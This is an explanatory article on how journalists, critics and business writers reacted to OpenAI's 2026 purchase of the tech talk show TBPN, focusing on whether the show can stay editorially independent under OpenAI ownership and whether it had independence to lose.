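# Press and industry reaction to OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN

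## The purchase and what was known about it in April 2026

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live talk show about technology and business that ran for three hours every weekday. It was OpenAI's first purchase of a media company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made its earlier acquisitions mostly to recruit people from AI and related firms. TBPN had aired dozens of segments on artificial intelligence since its launch, many of them about OpenAI and its competitors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026). Most of the argument that followed stems from OpenAI's having bought a show that regularly discussed it.

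### The show and the people who made it

John Coogan and Jordi Hays, two startup founders living in Los Angeles, began the show in October 2024 as a weekly podcast called the Technology Brothers. They recorded the first episodes in a dark room at the Jonathan Club downtown. In an interview for Television Academy's *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (2026), TBPN's president, Dylan Abruscato, said technology news, especially about AI, moved so fast that episodes felt stale by the time they reached listeners. He said the hosts went to three episodes a week, then five, then began broadcasting live and later added guests. The show took its new name and began its daily three-hour broadcast in March 2025, and some reports of the sale give that month as the launch.

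The show aired from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time on X, YouTube and several other platforms, of which X mattered most. Hays told Vanity Fair for its January profile that the pair had turned the X timeline "into an audiovisual show" (quoted in Roush, 2026, *The cult-like tech podcast that breaks news*). Abruscato described a fairly fixed running order. The hosts spent the first hour reacting to the day's news and posts, the second hour usually featured one or two prominent guests, and in the third a quick succession of founders announced products or new funding. The hosts banged a gong when a guest announced a fundraising.

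People often compared TBPN to *SportsCenter*, the ESPN sports news programme. In the summer of 2025, when AI laboratories were offering around $100 million to individual researchers, TBPN covered each move between laboratories the way a sports channel covers a player changing teams, with breaking-news alerts and trading cards for social media. Abruscato counted this coverage among the main causes of the show's growth.

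TBPN was small, but its guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Alex Karp of Palantir and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. Altman had appeared several times, most recently in February 2026.

Neither host had worked as a journalist. Hays had founded an advertising network that matched brands with YouTube influencers, and then Party Round, a company that helped startups raise money. Coogan had co-founded Soylent, which sells meal-replacement drinks, and later worked at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. Abruscato came from HQ Trivia, a live quiz app, and joined in 2025 to run the business side.

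Coogan and Altman had known each other for about 13 years. Altman invested in Coogan's first company, Soylent, in 2013, and they were also connected through Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran. The first deal Coogan came across at Founders Fund was OpenAI's funding round of late 2022, CTV News reported from his posts. Altman was also the first head of an AI laboratory to appear on TBPN, Coogan said in a statement carried by Public TV. Coogan volunteered this history on the day of the sale and called the deal a "full circle moment".

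### What OpenAI announced

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of applications, announced the purchase in a memo to staff. OpenAI (2026) published the memo the same day as *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, with a short statement from Hays. Simo had earlier been an executive at Facebook, where she was behind Facebook Watch, a video service for which the company commissioned original shows. At OpenAI she was also overseeing communications, because the post of chief communications officer had been empty since Hannah Wong left earlier in the year. Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, named Simo as the deal's internal champion. The Information's *Why OpenAI’s Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast* also reported that she led it, after a series of public relations stumbles. The day after the announcement, Simo said she was taking a planned medical leave of several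 weeks.

In her memo, she gave two reasons for buying the show. One concerned public debate. She wrote that OpenAI was not a typical company and that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us". Its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, she said, made it responsible for helping to create a space for "constructive conversation" about the changes AI causes, with builders and users at the centre. She argued that TBPN had already created such a space, so buying the show and helping it grow made more sense than building a copy.

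Simo's other reason was TBPN's staff, who had helped many brands market themselves online and whose ideas had impressed her. She wanted to use their talent "outside of the show" to improve the way OpenAI presents AI to the public. Coogan and Hays would therefore advise the company on its marketing while continuing to broadcast. Simo did not say how they would divide their time.

She did promise that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. TBPN called this commitment the "Editorial Independence Covenant" in its Substack announcement, Tubefilter (2026) reported.

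TBPN was to join OpenAI's Strategy organisation and report to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Lehane had worked in the Clinton White House, where he coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" and tried to discredit the president's pursuers during the Lewinsky scandal. He later helped Airbnb resist local housing rules. He then set up Fairshake, a super PAC (a fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections), through which the cryptocurrency industry campaigned against candidates hostile to it in 2024. According to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lehane advised Altman as a consultant when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, joined the company early the next year, and was in charge of its global policy by August.

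Lapowsky spoke to 18 people, including some who admire Lehane, and found his reputation as a ruthless operator well deserved. One friend said he was no "soulless fixer" and had to believe in a fight before taking it on. The work Lapowsky described was political, covering state AI bills, a California ballot measure and relations with both parties in Washington. Responsibility for a daily talk show was a different kind of work, and commentators immediately noticed that TBPN would report to him.

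The Wall Street Journal reported that TBPN would wind down its advertising business, which until then had been its source of income. Simo's memo did not mention this important term. The sponsors included the financial technology firms Ramp and Plaid, the New York Stock Exchange and Google's Gemini, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026). Gemini competes directly with ChatGPT, so one of OpenAI's main rivals had been helping to fund the show.

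Hays said in his statement that TBPN had criticised the industry at times, but that he was impressed by how open Altman and his colleagues were to feedback. He wanted to move "from commentary to real impact" on how people around the world receive and understand the technology. Abruscato gave a more practical explanation two months later, saying that the team had wanted to broadcast from Davos and the Milken Institute's conference and to tour colleges, but that a company of ten people that had never raised capital could not afford to.

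### The figures

OpenAI did not publish the price. Nearly every commentator used the Financial Times figure of "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which SiliconANGLE traced to a single source. Television Academy later mentioned a reported price of $100–125 million without naming the report. The two figures are compatible if the price was near the bottom of the first range, but neither is certain.

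TBPN took in about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and was on course for more than $30 million in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. That projection had risen quickly. When TBPN hired Abruscato, it aimed to triple revenue to $15 million in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. OpenAI planned to close the advertising business, so the $30 million projection was unlikely ever to be tested.

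TBPN said it was profitable, and it had chosen not to take outside investors. In 2025 Hays told Abram Brown, a journalist at The Information, that he and Coogan could probably raise $15 million within an hour, but added, "I believe that it would destroy us."

Reports in April put TBPN's staff at 11 and its audience at about 70,000 viewers per episode across all platforms. Abruscato gave the same audience figure in June, and it is probably TBPN's own count. Garbage Day's *The Show For Big Tech Sellouts Sold Out To Big Tech* checked the platforms individually and found smaller public numbers. The live streams usually drew between 4,000 and 7,000 views on YouTube, and one on X in the week of the sale had about 14,000. These counts leave out podcast listeners and LinkedIn viewers, so they do not refute the larger figure, but a good part of the 70,000 has to come from places where the public cannot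 check.

Coogan did not want a mass audience. In a LinkedIn post in March, he wrote that "something has gone very wrong" if TBPN ever reaches ten million subscribers, and he put its core audience at about 200,000 founders, executives and others with influential jobs in technology and finance.

### How the news broke

The news came out on a Thursday, the day after April Fools' Day, through an exclusive by Katie Deighton in the Wall Street Journal, Simo's memo and the hosts' own broadcast. Many people took it for a late joke, and Martin Peers wrote in The Information that some of them worked at OpenAI. Hays joked at the start of the show that it was "364 days until April Fool's", and Coogan, after reading out the headline from OpenAI's blog, had to assure viewers that it was real. CTV News dated the hosts' announcement to Wednesday, although the same report has Coogan confirming the deal on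 Thursday. The deal was also hard to believe because a few weeks earlier OpenAI's executives had told staff to concentrate on products for companies and cut back on "side quests", Simo's phrase for projects that distract from the main business. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) recalled that OpenAI had since shut down its video app Sora and paused plans for an erotic chatbot. A talk show looked like another side quest, and Simo was buying it after warning against them.

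### The kinds of response

Brown, writing a few days later, found that the reaction split by profession. Many journalists attacked the promise of independence, some arguing that Coogan and Hays were enthusiasts who seldom criticised anyone enough to need it. Almost everyone else offered congratulations.

Critics attacked the purchase within hours. In *OpenAI, Supposedly Tightening Its Focus on Its Core Products* (2026), John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, sarcastically likened TBPN's prospects to those of the Washington Post under Jeff Bezos. Historians and media critics looked for older parallels. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology and politics at the University of Washington, told the American public broadcaster NPR, in a report that Michigan Public republished, that the purchase resembled the publications that technology investors had started for themselves.

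Business writers mostly asked what OpenAI was getting for its money, and they disagreed sharply. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called it "a deal that makes no sense". Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, thought it could be defended as a way to reach an audience, hire communications staff, and bet on live video when AI can fake recorded video. Others considered the purchase in light of OpenAI's finances, since the company had announced a $122 billion funding round the same week.

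*OpenAI's TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing* (Hunt, 2026) listed the common questions about whether the deal was an acquihire (buying a company mainly to hire its people), a marketing play, a conflict of interest or just hype. Hunt thought they all rested on an outdated assumption that talent, media and distribution are bought separately. He runs the media business of the software company HubSpot, so he was also describing his own line of work.

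On the first day of coverage, Axios and SiliconANGLE both questioned whether executives at OpenAI's competitors would still agree to appear on a show that OpenAI owned.

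## Whether a show owned by OpenAI can be editorially independent

OpenAI said that it had no say over TBPN's programme after the sale, and that the sale agreement bound it to this. Many critics did not believe such a promise could work, and their doubts became the main objection to the purchase. OpenAI's influence over the show would also matter to a rival executive deciding whether to appear on it.

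### What OpenAI promised

The memo that OpenAI published promised that TBPN would run its own programming, choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. Simo called this independence "foundational to their credibility" and said OpenAI was explicitly protecting it in the agreement. The Wall Street Journal's report, which Daring Fireball quoted, also listed control of the production schedule. Abruscato mentioned branding as well in a post on X, according to Gold and Stelter's CNN report, *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast — it’s buying influence*.

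TBPN called the promise a covenant, which is a binding commitment in a contract. Agreements for the sale of companies usually contain several. Tubefilter's *TBPN makes millions by covering Silicon Valley like ‘SportsCenter’* (2026) summarizes TBPN's announcement: TBPN keeps full editorial control, and the covenant limits OpenAI's ability to influence coverage. These may be different promises, since a limit could still allow some influence, and only the covenant's wording could settle the question.

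Gold and Stelter reported that the companies did not disclose the terms of the sale. Simo, Lehane and Abruscato's descriptions of the covenant leave open how long it lasts, whether it would still apply if Coogan and Hays left, and whether OpenAI could change the show's budget, staff or length for reasons it considered commercial. The most serious gap is that neither Simo in her memo nor Lehane in his published remarks to CNN and Semafor named anyone who would decide whether OpenAI had broken its word.

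Lehane told CNN that the contract includes guarantees of editorial independence. These may be hard to enforce, because OpenAI owns TBPN and a subsidiary does not normally sue its parent. Coogan and Hays might be able to sue as the sellers, if the agreement allows it, but they would be suing their employer over a show it pays for. Sellers who worry about this can ask for stronger protection, such as an outside trustee who rules on complaints or a payment the buyer owes if it interferes. Lehane could have meant protections of this sort or only a promise of independence.

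In the ordinary course of management, a complaint about interference would go to Lehane, because TBPN reports to him.

### The critics' argument

Transformer, which also ran Lapowsky's profile of Lehane, made the most cautious version of the objection in one sentence of its weekly AI policy briefing, *AI populism's safety problem*. It said that TBPN's staff would report to Lehane and help with OpenAI's marketing and communications, which raised questions about the claim that the show would stay independent. Transformer did not try to answer those questions, which makes its objection hard to dispute.

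On Daring Fireball, Gruber mocked the idea that TBPN would stay independent. He offered the Washington Post under Bezos and CBS News under David Ellison as models of the independence it could expect, then joked that many publications had stayed independent while "reporting to the head of PR for a company they ostensibly cover". He did not develop the point further.

The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argued more fully that OpenAI contradicted itself by promising both that TBPN would be editorially independent and that it would help with the company's communications. OpenAI pays the salaries, decides where the show sits in the company and can replace staff at any time, so it can later take back any freedom it grants at the beginning.

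The Decoder's argument is that the show is not independent because OpenAI has power over it, however OpenAI uses that power. Simo and Lehane used "independence" to mean that OpenAI would not interfere. If OpenAI never interferes, it will have kept its promise as Simo meant it, but The Decoder could still consistently say that the show is not independent. Some of the disagreement in April came from people using the same word for both ideas.

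The Decoder's point about salaries and jobs is also too broad on its own. Every outlet with an owner has somebody who pays the staff and can replace them. If that were enough to destroy independence, hardly any newspaper or broadcaster would be independent. The argument is stronger when it is specific to this deal, because TBPN regularly covers OpenAI and the people who cover it would also work on the company's publicity.

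Gruber and The Decoder both said Lehane ran public relations or communications, which was Simo's job at the time. The mistake does not weaken their case much, since the hosts were going to do communications work whoever they reported to.

Om Malik, a San Francisco writer and investor who used to work in media, congratulated the founders on their sale and then attacked it in *Why OpenAI bought TBPN*, an essay on his website. He thought putting the show under Lehane was more revealing than putting it in the communications department would have been. "You don't put an editorially independent media property under your political operative," he wrote. A communications department handles announcements and reporters' questions, whereas Lehane had spent his career on campaigns to influence voters and legislators. Malik inferred that OpenAI wanted the show as part of a campaign to win acceptance for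 AI.

That is a reasonable inference from the reporting line, but Lehane may have taken on TBPN simply because he was available. The top communications post was empty and Simo was about to go on leave, so someone senior had to oversee the show.

Malik's historical comparisons are uneven. He began with Lenin's argument, made at the start of the twentieth century, that his revolution needed a newspaper of its own. Malik identified that newspaper as *Pravda*, which first appeared a decade later, in 1912. He was also wrong to add later that *Pravda* "was technically editorially independent too". For most of its life it was openly the organ of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and no covenant suggested otherwise. The comparison conveys Malik's contempt for the promise but does not help explain what might go wrong at TBPN.

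Malik's other comparison, to Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations industry, is more useful. Malik says Bernays presented products as representing a great change in society, and he thinks OpenAI is doing the same. Bernays also liked to have other people deliver his clients' message. In 1929, working for American Tobacco, he arranged for women to smoke in New York's Easter parade as a gesture of emancipation. The gesture would have been much less effective if the public had seen it as an advertisement. If the comparison holds, a company has good reason to want a show that looks independent, so the appearance of independence is no evidence that the company lacks influence.

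Malik also ridiculed the phrase "Editorial Independence Covenant", and he thought that mentioning editorial independence four times in a press release undermined the claim. OpenAI's memo uses the phrase once, so he may have been counting TBPN's announcement too. This part of his essay is weak, because critics would have had more to complain about if OpenAI had promised nothing, and an explicit promise at least gives the hosts something to hold the company to.

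Together, these writers make an argument that none of them makes in full. OpenAI pays the people who make the show and can replace them. Those people also advise OpenAI on how to present itself, and they answer to the executive who runs its political work. Anyone in that position has reasons to avoid harming OpenAI, even if no one tells them to. A promise not to interfere doesn't remove those reasons, so it cannot make the show independent.

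### How OpenAI and the hosts replied

Lehane's main reply was that editorial independence serves OpenAI's own interest. In Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026), he said the commitment to it was "built into the agreement" and argued that a place for conversations about AI is more effective the more independent it is, and the more people recognise it as independent. If he is right, OpenAI would gain nothing by using its power over salaries and jobs to influence the show, because a show that everyone took for a mouthpiece would lose much of the value OpenAI paid for.

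Margaret O'Mara, the historian who criticised the purchase on NPR, largely accepted Lehane's premise. She told Michigan Public that TBPN was a "double edged sword" for its owner, because people who see an outlet as a company mouthpiece may take its messages less seriously. Semafor also expected the change of owner to put off at least some guests and viewers. So the incentive Lehane described is real and was recognised by people with no interest in defending OpenAI.

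This incentive supports less than Lehane needs, however, because it only discourages interference that people notice. If a host drops a question before asking it, the show's reputation doesn't suffer, because nobody outside the studio knows. The incentive is also weakest when a story could do the most damage. A reputation for independence benefits OpenAI slowly, over years of broadcasts, while a damaging story can hurt the company in an afternoon. An executive who sensibly leaves the show alone most of the time might still be tempted to interfere with such a story.

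Lehane's comparisons did not help his case. He told Gold and Stelter that the deal resembled news outlets carrying sponsored content and sports teams having dedicated channels. But sponsors usually approve sponsored content, and viewers do not expect a team's channel to call for the manager to be fired. Both can be honest and popular, but neither is editorially independent in the sense Simo's memo used. Lehane also cited the resurgence of X under Elon Musk to Semafor as an example of what happens when a big company owns a media property. Semafor called the advantage of Musk's ownership "debatable at best".

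Altman replied on X, in a post that Axios reproduced, that TBPN was his favourite technology show and "I don't expect them to go any easier on us". He added that he would probably help with that by making the occasional stupid decision. He was describing what he expected, not committing OpenAI to anything. His public statement still has some value, because it would embarrass him as chief executive if the hosts later reported pressure from his staff.

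The Decoder said the joke avoided the obvious question of why OpenAI would buy the show if it did not want to influence coverage. Advertising income could not be the reason, since OpenAI was closing that business. If OpenAI only wanted better conversations about AI, it could have sponsored the show or started its own. Simo had given at least a partial answer. She wanted the staff's marketing talent as well as the programme, and sponsoring the show would not have brought the staff to OpenAI.

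The Decoder then suggested that OpenAI may care less about what TBPN's hosts say about the company than about how they portray AI as a whole. Surveys show high use of AI but low trust in it, and Simo had tied her wish for a "constructive conversation" to the company's mission. On this reading, Altman could be entirely sincere. He could tolerate or even welcome jokes about a failed product launch, as long as the show kept presenting AI as exciting and mostly good.

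Coogan's remarks on the day of the sale fit this reading rather well. According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI acquires TBPN in deal that preserves editorial independence* (2026), a summary of that day's broadcast, he told viewers that he cared more about a strong American AI industry with a variety of competitors than about OpenAI's success on its own. He recalled that at Founders Fund he had never regarded other investors' wins as losses for his own firm. These remarks should reassure a guest from Anthropic or Google, but not one who thinks the industry as a whole is moving too fast.

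OpenAI defended the hosts' marketing work by saying it would be separate from the programme. Lehane told CNN that their skills would be useful as OpenAI built "our own franchises and our own channels", which suggests separate projects. The hosts could also point out that they had already taken Google's money while discussing Google. Unlike many newspapers, TBPN had never assigned its commentary and its commercial work to different people. But in April, one of the companies it discussed became the hosts' employer.

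Even if the hosts keep their advisory work and the show as separate projects, they will bring what they learn from one to the other. If Coogan advises on the launch of a new model on Tuesday morning and discusses it on air that afternoon, he will still know what he learned in the meeting, including things he may not repeat. Some of the friendlier coverage assumed that the show itself would promote OpenAI. Tubefilter expected TBPN to serve as a loudspeaker for the company and compared it with *Patch Notes* and *Creator Insider*, the programmes in which Twitch and YouTube explain their own products. Shontell's Fortune article listed a channel for OpenAI's own marketing as the first benefit, and mentioned the founders' assurance about editorial integrity only as a qualification to it. OpenAI could get part of this benefit from the hosts' advice alone, but it would have to use the programme to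 get all of it.

The Decoder did not consider how hard it would be for OpenAI to replace Coogan and Hays. OpenAI paid a very large sum for a very small company, and the show depends on its two hosts. If OpenAI dismissed them over a broadcast, it would lose most of what it bought. That gives them more bargaining power than most employees have. The sale presumably also made them rich, so they depend less on their jobs. How much this helps depends on the payment terms, which neither side has disclosed. Buyers of small companies often hold back part of the price until the founders have stayed for several years. If OpenAI did so, Coogan and Hays stood to lose a good deal of money by falling out with the company, and the purchase made them more cautious.

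### A damaging story during a broadcast

A hypothetical case shows where the covenant would help. Suppose that while TBPN is on air at 11.40 on a weekday morning, a newspaper reports that OpenAI released a model after its safety staff asked for a delay. The hosts usually spend that hour reacting to news and posts.

The covenant protects the hosts best in the next few minutes. Lehane is not allowed to message the producer to keep the story off the air. If he did, he would create a record of a clear breach, and Coogan could read the message to the audience. Being live also helps, as Coogan argued on the day of the sale. "We can say whatever we want because we're live," he told viewers, adding that the hosts did not have to run anything past anyone. The hosts work without a script, and no one at OpenAI would have time to review one. Silence would also look odd, because much of TBPN's audience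 watches on X, where everyone else would be discussing the report.

So the hosts would very probably mention an internal safety dispute, but they would still have to decide whether to give it three minutes or forty, and whether to treat it as a scandal or as the sort of argument every laboratory has before a launch. These choices could favour OpenAI without anyone at the company intervening. The hosts know that OpenAI pays them, and they know what it hopes the show will do, because Simo published it. Coogan also has reason to be grateful to Altman, who, according to TBPN Digest, helped to resolve a financing crisis at his first company. Fortune (2026), in its newsletter on AI, observed that "constructive" was "doing a lot of work" in Simo's memo. A host who wanted to be constructive might decide that forty minutes on the dispute would not be, and believe that the decision was entirely his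 own.

A gentle segment about the safety story might reflect Hays's own judgement. Well before the sale, he complained to the New Yorker about AI executives who came on the show and cheerfully described their products as a way to displace labour. His advice to them, which TheWrap's *The Media Front* quoted, was "Say it better." A host who already thinks the industry's main problem is poor explanation does not have to censor himself to suit OpenAI, so the covenant is easy for OpenAI to keep. A gentle segment therefore would not show that ownership had changed anything.

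Lehane told CNN that he wanted to "let these guys cook", but his reputation may make people who work for him careful around him without being asked. Lapowsky described a published account of how the cryptocurrency lobby, with Lehane's guidance, had dealt with its opponents. In it, a political operative characterised the lobby's approach as a threat to end the career of anyone even slightly critical. A former OpenAI employee told Lapowsky that colleagues who read the account were stunned. The account concerned political enemies, and nothing in it suggests that Lehane treats his own staff this way.

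By the second hour the hosts would want guests. Under the covenant, they could invite anyone, including the safety researcher who objected or a competitor's head of safety. But the researcher may not want to explain herself on a programme that OpenAI owns, and the competitor may have stopped appearing. OpenAI, meanwhile, can supply a well-briefed executive within minutes. Viewers would then hear mostly from the company, even though the hosts had chosen their guest freely.

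If the hosts had advised on that model's launch, they might have heard about the requested delay weeks earlier. As employees they would presumably owe OpenAI confidentiality, so they could not confirm the report, and discussing it as though it were news to them would mislead the audience. To be honest, they would have to say that they had worked on the launch and could not comment. The show would then have failed to cover the biggest story of the day, even though no one had broken the covenant. OpenAI could reduce this risk by keeping the hosts away from products they are likely to discuss, but Simo's memo does not mention any such rule.

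Being live does not protect the show's independence after the broadcast ends. Staff also select and edit material for TBPN's newsletter and short clips, and far more people may see a clip than watched the show. Staff could leave a clip out without being told to. The hosts would also be unlikely to investigate the story the next day. "We were never in the scoop industry," Coogan said on the day of the sale, and Hays added that they used to send companies offering exclusives to the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times or Bloomberg. TheWrap therefore saw little risk of TBPN unearthing anything unflattering about OpenAI or its competitors. Martin Peers of The Information thought this made the promise of independence irrelevant, a view that depends on what the show was like before the sale.

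A contract can prohibit acts that somebody could later prove, such as an order to drop a subject, a veto on a guest, a demand to see questions in advance, or perhaps a dismissal. It can do very little about a subject the hosts never raise or a question they decide not to ask, since OpenAI has done nothing that would count as a breach. Other acts would be ambiguous. If OpenAI cut the show's travel budget six months after an awkward broadcast, it could cite costs, and Coogan and Hays would have to prove another motive. It is also unknown whether the covenant covers budgets.

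The critics are therefore right that a promise of non-interference cannot secure independence, if independence includes freedom from the hosts' own reasons for caution. But they were too quick to treat the promise as worthless. Owners often control coverage through direct orders, and a show is better protected if its owner cannot give them. In the hypothetical case, the covenant and the live format together would probably get the story on air.

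### Whether losing the advertising made the show freer

OpenAI's plan to wind down TBPN's advertising business can be used to argue for or against the show's independence. Advertisers influence coverage too, and the founders who came on to announce their funding rounds were also possible sponsors. Without advertising, the hosts would have no commercial reason to flatter any of them. They could criticise Ramp or Gemini without risking a contract, and would have more time for the programme because they would no longer sell or read advertisements. Lehane told Semafor that a large part of the plan was to give TBPN the resources to reach more people.

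TBPN's money would then come from a single source. If 15 sponsors had paid equal shares of the $30 million that TBPN expected in 2026, each would have contributed $2 million, or about 7 per cent. Losing one of them over a segment would have hurt, but TBPN would have survived and could probably have replaced the sponsor. Once OpenAI covers all the costs, TBPN has no replacement for it. The hosts become freer to criticise every company except OpenAI, and the show's treatment of OpenAI was what people were worried about.

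Advertising income would also have made it easier for the hosts to argue with OpenAI, because if the argument went badly, they could have left and expected sponsors to follow. After a year or two without a sales operation, they would have to rebuild one. The end of advertising also weakens the check that Lehane relied on. If viewers decided that TBPN had become a mouthpiece and left, the loss of sponsor revenue would have forced the show to respond, whereas on a company budget its managers could ignore the smaller audience if they didn't care about it.

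Hunt, writing in Fortune (2026), objected to the assumption that a technology company's purchase must turn content into marketing and drive the audience away. He argued that this overlooks the business model and whether it includes a commitment to preserving editorial quality. That condition is fair, but OpenAI's plan in April did not clearly meet it. The plan replaced TBPN's business model with funding from OpenAI, at least until advertisers returned later in the year, so OpenAI would have to judge the show by something other than its revenue. Lehane suggested a possible alternative when he told Gold and Stelter that he wanted the hosts to reach "bigger and bigger audiences" as it became more important to explain "the how and the why behind AI".

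## Whether TBPN had any independence to lose

Some critics of the purchase thought the argument over the covenant didn't matter. In their view, OpenAI had little to corrupt because TBPN had always promoted the companies it talked about. Patrick Redford made this case at the greatest length in Defector's *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In-House At OpenAI*. He called the online hand-wringing "understandable but unwarranted" and wrote that nothing would have to change, because TBPN's devoted cheering for the powerful had amounted to marketing even when the show was independent.

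Redford liked the hosts. He found them funny and well informed, and thought their sports-style coverage of hiring was useful and amusing. But he complained that their irreverence was a pose with no editorial commitment behind it. He cited an October 2025 New York Times profile in which Coogan and Hays said they did not consider themselves journalists. He argued that executives such as Larry Ellison of Oracle and Alex Karp enjoyed the show because they could count on a friendly chat. "What good is independence to a hype man?" he asked, comparing TBPN's relation to the technology industry with that of the television pitchman Vince Shlomi to the Slap Chop, a kitchen gadget he sold.

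In *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) described TBPN as known for "puffball interviews" and quoted Redford approvingly. He set the purchase against OpenAI's coverage elsewhere, about lawsuits from the families of ChatGPT users who had killed themselves and about its hasty contract with the Pentagon. He took Simo's "constructive conversation" to mean one without journalists, and TBPN already suited that purpose.

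Martin Peers reached a similar conclusion with less hostility. In a passage from The Information that Gold and Stelter quoted, he asked, "Independence for what purpose?" He could not imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI, and he thought that was fine because he saw a place for technology people to talk to one another.

Neither OpenAI nor the hosts really disputed this description. Lehane told Gold and Stelter that the show was about explaining the ideas behind AI, not scoops. Hays had told the New Yorker in February that he and Coogan were enthusiasts and fans, in a passage excerpted in RealClearBooks' *“TBPN” and the Rise of the Tech-Friendly Talk Show* (2026). Elizabeth Spiers, a media strategist and co-founder of Gawker, told NPR in the report Michigan Public republished that the hosts generally believed most of what Silicon Valley did was good for society. She was describing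 a conviction rather than the service to the industry that Redford described.

### Reporting and access

Peers's question makes sense only if TBPN and a newspaper do different work. A reporter investigating a company looks for things the company wants to keep private. She needs documents and interviews with former employees as well as the chief executive, and an employer who will publish even if the company stops returning her calls. The New Yorker published an 18,000-word article of this kind about Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, within about a week of the sale. According to *OpenAI #16*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, the article described some seventy pages of Slack messages that Ilya Sutskever, a board member, had compiled to show why Altman should not run OpenAI. It also drew on notes that Dario Amodei made of tense meetings with Altman before leaving to found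 Anthropic. Altman disputed parts of the article but could not stop its publication.

TBPN needs Altman to appear on the show. If a host embarrasses him, he can decline the next invitation, and other executives may notice. A show that depends on access therefore has a reason to be gentle with its guests, whoever owns it. In return, its viewers hear executives talk at length, in technical detail, to people who know enough to follow. These interviews can be useful, but executives seldom say anything in them that they did not want to say.

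Even the show's news was of this sort. Roush had called it a podcast that breaks news, and guests did announce things on air. On the day Julia Black visited for her Vanity Fair profile, *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?* (2026), the defence manufacturer Hadrian used the programme to announce a $260 million funding round. But this was Hadrian's own news, and the company chose when to release it. The Ankler's *Why OpenAI Needs ‘TBPN.’ Badly* suggested that TBPN may care less about breaking stories than about "accelerating consensus". That is probably a fair description of what happens when the same few hundred founders and investors hear one interpretation of the day's events.

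If independence means the freedom to publish what powerful companies want hidden, Redford and Peers were right that TBPN had little use for it.

### How the hosts questioned people before the sale

An October 2025 interview, which TBPN published with a transcript, illustrates the hosts' manner. Altman and Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, came on ten days after OpenAI launched its Sora video app. Coogan began by saying how much he had been enjoying the app and asked for their favourite videos. When Altman noticed betting odds scrolling across the screen and joked about moving the market, Hays assured him that they were there to talk about Sora.

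Some of the questions were good. Coogan asked why the app had no advertising and where the model still got physics wrong. Hays asked how soon competitors would copy its main feature, which let people put themselves and their friends into videos. When Peebles said that 70 per cent of users were making videos, Coogan asked how they split their time between making videos and scrolling. Peebles conceded that OpenAI still needed to study this. That was useful to establish, because someone who makes one clip and then scrolls for an hour counts towards the 70 per cent.

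On other subjects the hosts helped their guests out. Coogan raised the popular demand for labels on AI-generated video, but immediately suggested that people might not really want them and added that he only cared whether a video was good, so Altman had only to agree. Hays asked how Altman divided computing power between Sora and the rest of the business, and Altman replied that he now spent his days trying to get more of it so that he would not have to choose. Neither host pressed him, though the subject was important. Five months later OpenAI shut Sora down while refocusing on core products that need a lot of computing power. Coogan told Altman that he was doing a great job of bringing his supply chain under control and that it seemed crazy to bet against him.

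Black found that the show could also give friends a "soft landing" when they were in trouble. In July 2025 false rumours blamed a cloud-seeding company for the floods that killed more than 130 people in Texas. The hosts had its founder, Augustus Doricko, on the show. He was a friend of theirs, though he also had a good answer to the rumours. The hosts were harsher with Black herself. After she wrote a somewhat critical article about Christianity in the technology industry, which touched on some of their friends, they spent 40 minutes picking it apart, and Hays said on air that she lacked the "literary chops" for truly groundbreaking work. He later rang her to make peace.

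By November 2025 the hosts were tired of hearing that they applauded everything. Hays told Black that they felt responsible for calling out big players, including those who came on the show. Black noted that they had begun to talk more about chatbot-induced psychosis, job losses, and the industry's eagerness to get into adult content and gambling. OpenAI was open to criticism on at least two of these subjects, since it faced lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users and had been planning an erotic chatbot. The hosts had also put a "Slop vs. Farm Debate" near the start of a TBPN episode on Sora 2, slop being the usual word for worthless AI-generated material. This suggests that Redford's account was somewhat too simple and that the hosts were becoming a little more willing to criticise a few months before they sold, though it doesn't make TBPN a critical programme.

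### What a friendly show can still lose

Redford's comparison with the Slap Chop is flawed because Shlomi sold one product, while TBPN was enthusiastic about every company's products. A show can be thoroughly biased towards an industry and still be fair between the companies in it. For an audience of investors, founders and engineers, that may well be more useful than fairness about the industry as a whole, since they don't need TBPN to tell them whether technology is good but may want to know whether Google's new model is better than OpenAI's.

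Before the sale, Hays told Black that TBPN aimed to be the "Switzerland of technology", and the show often had competing companies or funds on the same episode. He said a media product created by a single venture fund would be "default boring" because the fund would naturally promote its own portfolio. Black agreed that TBPN was more objective than in-house media. When she asked about selling, Hays said, "I can't imagine any acquisition scenario that doesn't make the content worse." OpenAI owned the show within months. His remarks do not prove that it got worse, but they count against the claim that there was nothing to lose, since he was one of the two people who knew the show best.

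The interviews with Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini was one of 22 sponsors listed with the interview in which he promoted Sora. He returned in February 2026 and discussed Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, among other things, according to TBPN's description. Anthropic could have sent someone to answer him on the same terms then, but after April that person would be appearing on a show that Altman's company owned.

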